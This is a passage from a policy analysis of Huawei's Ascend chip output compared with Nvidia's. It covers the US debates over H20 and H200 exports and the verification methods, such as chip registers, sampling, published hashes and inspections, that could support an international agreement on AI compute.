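This conclusion is much safer than the chip count behind it. If Huawei made 3 million chips, twice Epoch AI's median, with the same mix, it would still produce less than 8% of Nvidia's computing capacity. If it made 3 million 910Cs, the sort of number White House officials had in mind, it would produce about 10%. In the Council on Foreign Relations' high scenario, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and its share is still about 4%, partly because the scenario assumes that Nvidia makes 6.75 million.

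The chips' performance in use could change the comparison in either direction. The Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with 79% on paper. By contrast, UDN reports that the 950DT performed 30 to 40% as well as a B200 at running models in DeepSeek's published results. Its rated speed is only about 23% of a B200's. The 950DT's high memory bandwidth probably helps. DeepSeek also wrote the software for the test, so other users may not do as well. If every Ascend performed 1.7 times as well as its rating suggests, Huawei's share would still be only about 6.5%.

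### Observations that would separate the estimates

Huawei almost certainly made hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips in 2025, and at least some of them contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. Its output, measured in computing power, is a small fraction of Nvidia's in every estimate in the table. The serious disputes are over how many dies SMIC made in 2025 and how many 910Cs and 950DTs Huawei could get memory for in 2026.

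The easiest way to resolve part of this disagreement would be for the Commerce Department to say whether its figure of 200,000 included chips with TSMC dies. If it did, that figure and SemiAnalysis's cannot both be right. If it did not, the department has a low estimate of SMIC's output, which other analysts should be testing.

A dated count of installed chips would test the total directly. Huawei announced in September 2026 that customers had deployed over 1,000 of its 910C "super-nodes" (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). If each has 384 chips, like the CloudMatrix 384, that makes at least 384,000 910Cs. This is more than Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 for all Ascends made in 2025, but the super-nodes could include chips made in 2024 and in the first nine months of 2026. If Huawei had reached 1,000 super-nodes by the end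 of 2025, the ceiling would have been very hard to defend, since SemiAnalysis credits Huawei with only about 50,000 910Cs in 2024. Huawei also has a strong incentive to make its deployments sound large, so a count from the buyers would be better evidence.

For 2026, the most useful evidence would be 910Cs with readable production dates. SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 averages about 54,000 chips a month. At that rate, memory for 36,000 chips would last less than three weeks, and memory for 430,000 would last eight months. If buyers were still receiving large numbers of newly made 910Cs in the second half of 2026, Huawei must have had much more memory than the low estimates allow. Opening some of these chips would also show who made the dies. Patel and colleagues expected TSMC's stock to run out by about June 2026, so a steady supply of later chips with SMIC dies would support their view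 of SMIC's output. If Huawei stopped making 910Cs early in the year, it could have run short of memory or dies, or decided to move customers to the 950.

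## What compute governance can and cannot rest on these estimates

An estimate is good enough for a decision if its likely error would not reverse the answer, so a figure can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Whether SMIC made 0.5 million or 2.5 million dies in 2025 matters little to someone judging whether Huawei is about to overtake Nvidia, but someone enforcing a treaty on chip production needs to know which it was.

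### How much error a decision can bear

| Question | Comparison behind it | Error that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will Huawei produce less than half as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026? | About 3.8% of Nvidia's output | A factor of 13 |
| Would a million exported H200s exceed Huawei's own output in 2026? | 1 million against 880,000 H100-equivalents | 14% |
| Has an exporter that sold 4% more than its quota broken the rule? | 104 chips for every 100 allowed | 4% |
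| Does anyone have a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents? | One part in 200 of the world's stock | 0.5% |

The first comparison can hold despite errors much larger than a factor of two. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's computing capacity. The Council's other figures are consistent with this. It assumes Huawei makes 800,000 Ascends in 2025, and a hundred times that is 80 million. In its high scenario, 4 million Ascends are worth 2% of Nvidia's output in 2027, so 80 million would be worth about 40%.

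But a small share of Nvidia's output can still be a lot of chips. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for almost nine clusters of 100,000, so we can't infer much from the comparison with Nvidia about whether a Chinese company could train one very large model.

Ruling out a hidden cluster requires much greater accuracy. About 20 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2025. An error of 5% would be excellent in this field, but it would amount to a million H100-equivalents, ten times a cluster of 100,000. Suppose a treaty body wants a 95% chance of noticing that 100,000 are missing and will accept a false alarm one time in twenty. The missing amount must then be about 3.3 times the standard error of the count (the typical size of its random error), so the standard error can be no more than about 30,000, or 0.15% of the stock. The 90% interval for chips smuggled into China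 alone is more than a million wide.

### The arguments over the H20 and the H200

IFP's case against H20 sales in April 2025 shows that a rough estimate can still support a conclusion. IFP put Huawei's 910C at about 60% of an H100's performance when running models, and the H20 at 120%. On those figures, the million 910Cs that IFP thought Huawei could build from its stockpiles would match 600,000 H100s, while the 1.3 million H20s on order would match 1.56 million. Huawei would have needed 2.6 million 910Cs to replace the order.

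IFP's other argument did not depend on Huawei. US rules barred H20s from Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. To comply, the buyers would have had to spread their chips over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 each, which IFP thought unlikely. An order half as large would still have needed about 240. Soon after IFP published the argument, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it the exports broke the supercomputer rule.

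Kessler's low estimate of Huawei's capacity was only weeks old when the administration let H20 sales resume that summer, but it did not support the change. According to Wccftech, David Sacks argued that the H20 could act as a bulwark against Huawei and hinted that its return was part of the trade talks with China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected that the chip had helped companies such as DeepSeek. These arguments do not depend on an estimate of how many chips are produced.

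Production figures mattered more in the debate about the H200. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deliberations as saying that Trump approved the sales after concluding that Huawei already offered comparable systems. Officials reportedly also considered the forecast of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. That forecast was at least ten times the capacity Kessler had given for 2025, and Tom's Hardware contrasts it with a reported plan for 600,000.

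Moolenaar disputed both points in the House Select Committee on China's letter to the Commerce Secretary. He noted that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip rack only by using more than five times as many chips, and that this comparison leaves out each country's total computing capacity. He asked for a briefing on the evidence behind the decision, to be held by 15 January 2026, the day the new licensing rule took effect.

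Opponents of the sales also had to assume how many H200s China would buy. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed 3 million in 2026 and concluded that this was more computing capacity than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. IFP is short for the Institute for Progress, and its *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to a million. An H200 has about the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100, so the exports are easy to compare with Huawei's output:

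| Huawei's output in 2026 | H100-equivalents | 1 million H200s, as a multiple of it | 3 million H200s, as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 910Cs, the reported plan | 474,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 million Ascends, Epoch AI's median | 880,000 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Twice Epoch AI's median | 1.76 million | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 3 million 910Cs, one reading of "a few million" | 2.37 million | 0.4 | 1.3 |

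Three million H200s would exceed Huawei's output in every row, so the Council's comparison for 2026 holds whichever production estimate is right. But it depends on the number of exports, because with a million H200s it holds only in the first two rows. The weaker claim that the sales would add a great deal to China's supply holds in every row, since even in the last one a million H200s would add 42%.

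Other arguments in the debate did not depend on production. The day before the rule took effect, former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger told a House hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Sacks had said earlier, in Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), that China was turning the chips down in favour of its own. If that had lasted, the size of any quota would hardly have mattered. However, according to Legis1, the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China came at a hearing in July 2026.

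### A quota with legal force

The rule needs much better numbers than the debate did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. Applicants must report the US number and certify that they meet the limit. Before each export, an independent US laboratory must also test the performance of the chips, or a sample of them, but it doesn't check how many the company has sold.

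Suppose an exporter has shipped 2 million chips to US customers and 1.04 million to China, which is 4% over the limit of half the US number. An outsider's estimate of each number could be off by a factor of 1.4. If the two errors are unrelated, the outsider would put the ratio of Chinese to US shipments somewhere between 0.32 and 0.84. That estimate would probably expose an exporter that had sold twice its quota, but not this one. The Bureau therefore has to rely on the exporter's own records, and it has said it will routinely check the certifications.

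Applicants must also certify that production for China takes no factory capacity away from US customers, which would be hard to show even with honest records. The H20 is a cut-down H200, so both should fit about 28 to a CoWoS wafer, and a million H200s would need about 36,000 wafers. Epoch AI could not assign about 84,000 wafers of 2025 packaging supply. That supply would easily cover a million H200s if it was idle, but not if it was used for chips that Epoch AI missed. Selling the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock would require no new capacity.

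### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors have a method for checking whether anything has gone missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, asks each one to account for its uranium and plutonium over a set period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the plutonium a plant should hold and the amount inspectors measure is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors have to decide whether the difference is too large for error to explain. A large reprocessing plant can extract about 8 tonnes of plutonium from used fuel each year. A 1% error is 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Measurement error can therefore hide a bomb's worth of plutonium, just as error in an estimate of the world's accelerators can hide a cluster,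 so inspectors also use cameras, seals and checks of the building's design.

The table applies the method to an invented country whose shipment and scrap records are assumed to be exact. It compares the errors a good chip register might have with those of a fairly good outside estimate.

| Entry | Chips | Standard error, register | Standard error, outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
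| Received during the year | 400,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Shipped abroad | 50,000 | | |
| Scrapped | 30,000 | | |
| Closing stock | 1,280,000 | 12,800 | 128,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 40,000 | 18,000 | 167,000 |

The country should have 1,320,000 chips left, so 40,000 are missing. If inspectors accept a false alarm one time in twenty, they can use the register to justify an investigation when more than about 30,000 chips are missing. With the outside estimate, they would have to wait until about 275,000 were missing, enough for nearly three clusters of 100,000.

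A cheat who knew the threshold could take 20,000 chips every year. Inspectors would be more likely to notice if they added several years together. Each year's closing count is also the next year's opening count, so errors in all but the first and last counts cancel.

Inspectors can count chips individually, which is a big advantage over plutonium. If they have a complete list of chips and their locations, they can check a random sample instead of counting every chip. Suppose the list has 20 million chips and 100,000 of them are not where they should be. Inspectors who ask to see 600 chips at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 10,000 were missing, they would have to ask for about 6,000 to have the same chance. Sampling takes far less work than estimating the world's stock to within 0.15%, but it cannot find a chip that was never on the list.

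### Why OPEC does not take its members' word

Without such a list, governments could ask a panel of outsiders to estimate production, much as OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, does. OPEC sets output targets, so a member that pumps too much has a reason to underreport. Before the targets are set, a member may instead want a high figure, because a cut from a higher starting point leaves it with more output. In 2016, during negotiations over cuts, Iraq complained that outside estimates of its output were too low. OPEC publishes the figures its members report but judges the members by the average of several "secondary sources", mostly consultancies and trade publications that follow tankers and talk to traders.

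This means no member decides its own final figure, but the producers still choose the sources. In 2022 OPEC and its partners dropped the International Energy Agency, which advises oil-importing countries, and in 2025 they dropped the US government's energy statistics agency. Averaging also does little to correct errors that the sources share. And a reliable figure does not make members keep to their targets, which some have repeatedly exceeded.

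The practice would work less well for chips. Tankers are visible from space, while a cargo plane can carry thousands of accelerators in plain boxes. A panel would also have to agree on what to count. The geometric mean of the Commerce Department's 200,000 Ascends and SemiAnalysis's 805,000 is about 401,000. If the department left out chips with TSMC dies and SemiAnalysis included them, this mean would be wrong under either definition.

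### What access would add

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A government can use satellite images, customs data, financial records, energy data and whistleblowers without the other country's permission. Each has an obvious weakness. For example, a country can avoid customs records by making its own chips or using old ones, and can hide a data centre's heat by pumping it into a large body of water. Inspecting a chip factory requires permission but can show directly how many chips the factory makes. A few days with SMIC's production records would probably settle how many Ascend dies it made in 2025.

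*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that a country's declared data centres follow the rules from checking that it has no undeclared ones. A simple cap on how much computing capacity each country may own needs only the second check. A broader agreement needs both, and it is only as strong as the weaker one. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, a country that wants to cheat will build a hidden cluster.

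They propose six layers of checks, each meant to be able to do both tasks:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The sensors cannot find a cluster that nobody has declared, so inspectors would also track random samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches of suspicious sites only as supplements, because a careful government could evade them. But evasion can bring more people into the secret, and any of them could talk. A government that put a data centre underwater, for example, might have to hire one of the few companies that know how. Baker and colleagues also think the three technical layers could probably be circumvented until engineers have done much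 more work on them, while the three that rely on people could start fairly soon.

Following chips from the factory requires a trustworthy list of what the factory made. Cankaya thinks TSMC almost certainly has one, because it needs the identifiers in its dies to track production, but he worries that someone could alter the list. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing process secrets by photographing screens. An insider with that kind of access might also be able to delete chips from a database to help smugglers.

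Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a hash of the list, a short string of characters computed from it. Nobody can work out the list from the hash, but changing a single entry would produce a different hash. TSMC would publish a new one whenever it added a batch of chips. If investigators later needed the list, they could check that nobody had altered it since the hash was published. Cankaya says this would cost practically nothing.

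The hash would protect a record of what TSMC made, but that record wouldn't show who has it. TSMC's list presumably includes the dies it made for Sophgo that ended up with Huawei. The list also counts dies rather than finished chips, because TSMC writes the identifiers before packaging. If it had 10 million dies and packaging ruined 3% of them, 300,000 would never appear in any data centre. That is enough for 150,000 two-die chips, so inspectors would also need the packaging companies' scrap records to account for them.

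### Objections and replies

A government could build a factory and not declare it. According to Patel and colleagues, US export controls do not cover all the factories Huawei is building. Even a small undeclared factory would matter. A line that started 1,000 wafers a month would have only about 2% of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues estimate for SMIC at the end of 2025, but it could make about 110,000 910Cs a year, or 88,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes 77 dies per wafer, a 30% yield and an 80% packaging yield.

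However, those chips would also need HBM. At 128 gigabytes per chip and CXMT's estimated yields, that memory would take about 4,000 wafers a month, four times as many as the secret factory used for processors. The factory would also need lithography machines, packaging machines and hundreds of trained people. Inspectors who tracked all of these would have several chances to notice the factory. This reply is weaker for a chip like the 950PR, which apparently doesn't use HBM, and it will get weaker as China makes more of its own machines.

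As Baker and colleagues say, chips that already exist are a harder problem. They think inspectors could trace the location and owners of many of them afterwards, but perhaps not all. If the world's stock triples in a year, the old chips soon become a small part of it, but a treaty that slowed production would keep them important for longer. Growth also wouldn't shrink a hidden stock of a million H100-equivalents, and Baker and colleagues expect better algorithms to make a given number of chips more capable over time. They conclude that verification can't prevent violations of a given size forever, although it could give governments time to prepare. Cankaya's proposal would help with chips that TSMC has already made, if TSMC still has the records. The hash would be more believable if TSMC published it before anyone had a reason to dispute it.

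The hash does not reveal customers, volumes or yields, which companies will object to disclosing through production records. If a dispute arose, TSMC could show the full list only to cleared inspectors. Baker and colleagues add that a list of who owns chips is much less sensitive than the models and code running on them. A rival could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. Still, a company's yield and its customers' orders are worth money to competitors, and confidentiality depends on the people who handle the records.

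Giving a number legal force under a treaty gives people a new reason to falsify it. Estimators who copy others worry least about this objection today, but it could become the most serious one under a treaty.

Repeating someone else's count of Ascend chips does not currently change anyone's quota. Under the H200 rule, however, an exporter can sell one more chip to China for every two it records as going to US customers. If it relabelled 200,000 chips that had gone to other countries as US sales, its limit would rise by 100,000.

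One reply is to compare records kept by parties with different interests. An exporter that invents US customers needs those customers to confirm that they received the chips. This works between independent companies, but a government can order all of its companies to falsify their records consistently. Cankaya assumes this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, but argues that random checks can still deter cheating, because a government that wants to keep its cheating secret fails if inspectors catch it once. It will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught is greater than what it expects to gain.

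Deterrence is weaker if the government can blame a missing chip on an honest mistake. If owners had accidentally mislaid 1% of the 20 million chips on the list, a sample of 600 would include about six missing chips on average with no cheating, and about nine if someone had also diverted 100,000. Inspectors could not use one such sample to tell whether chips had been diverted, so they would need a larger sample or an explanation for each missing chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site, and only later demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties.
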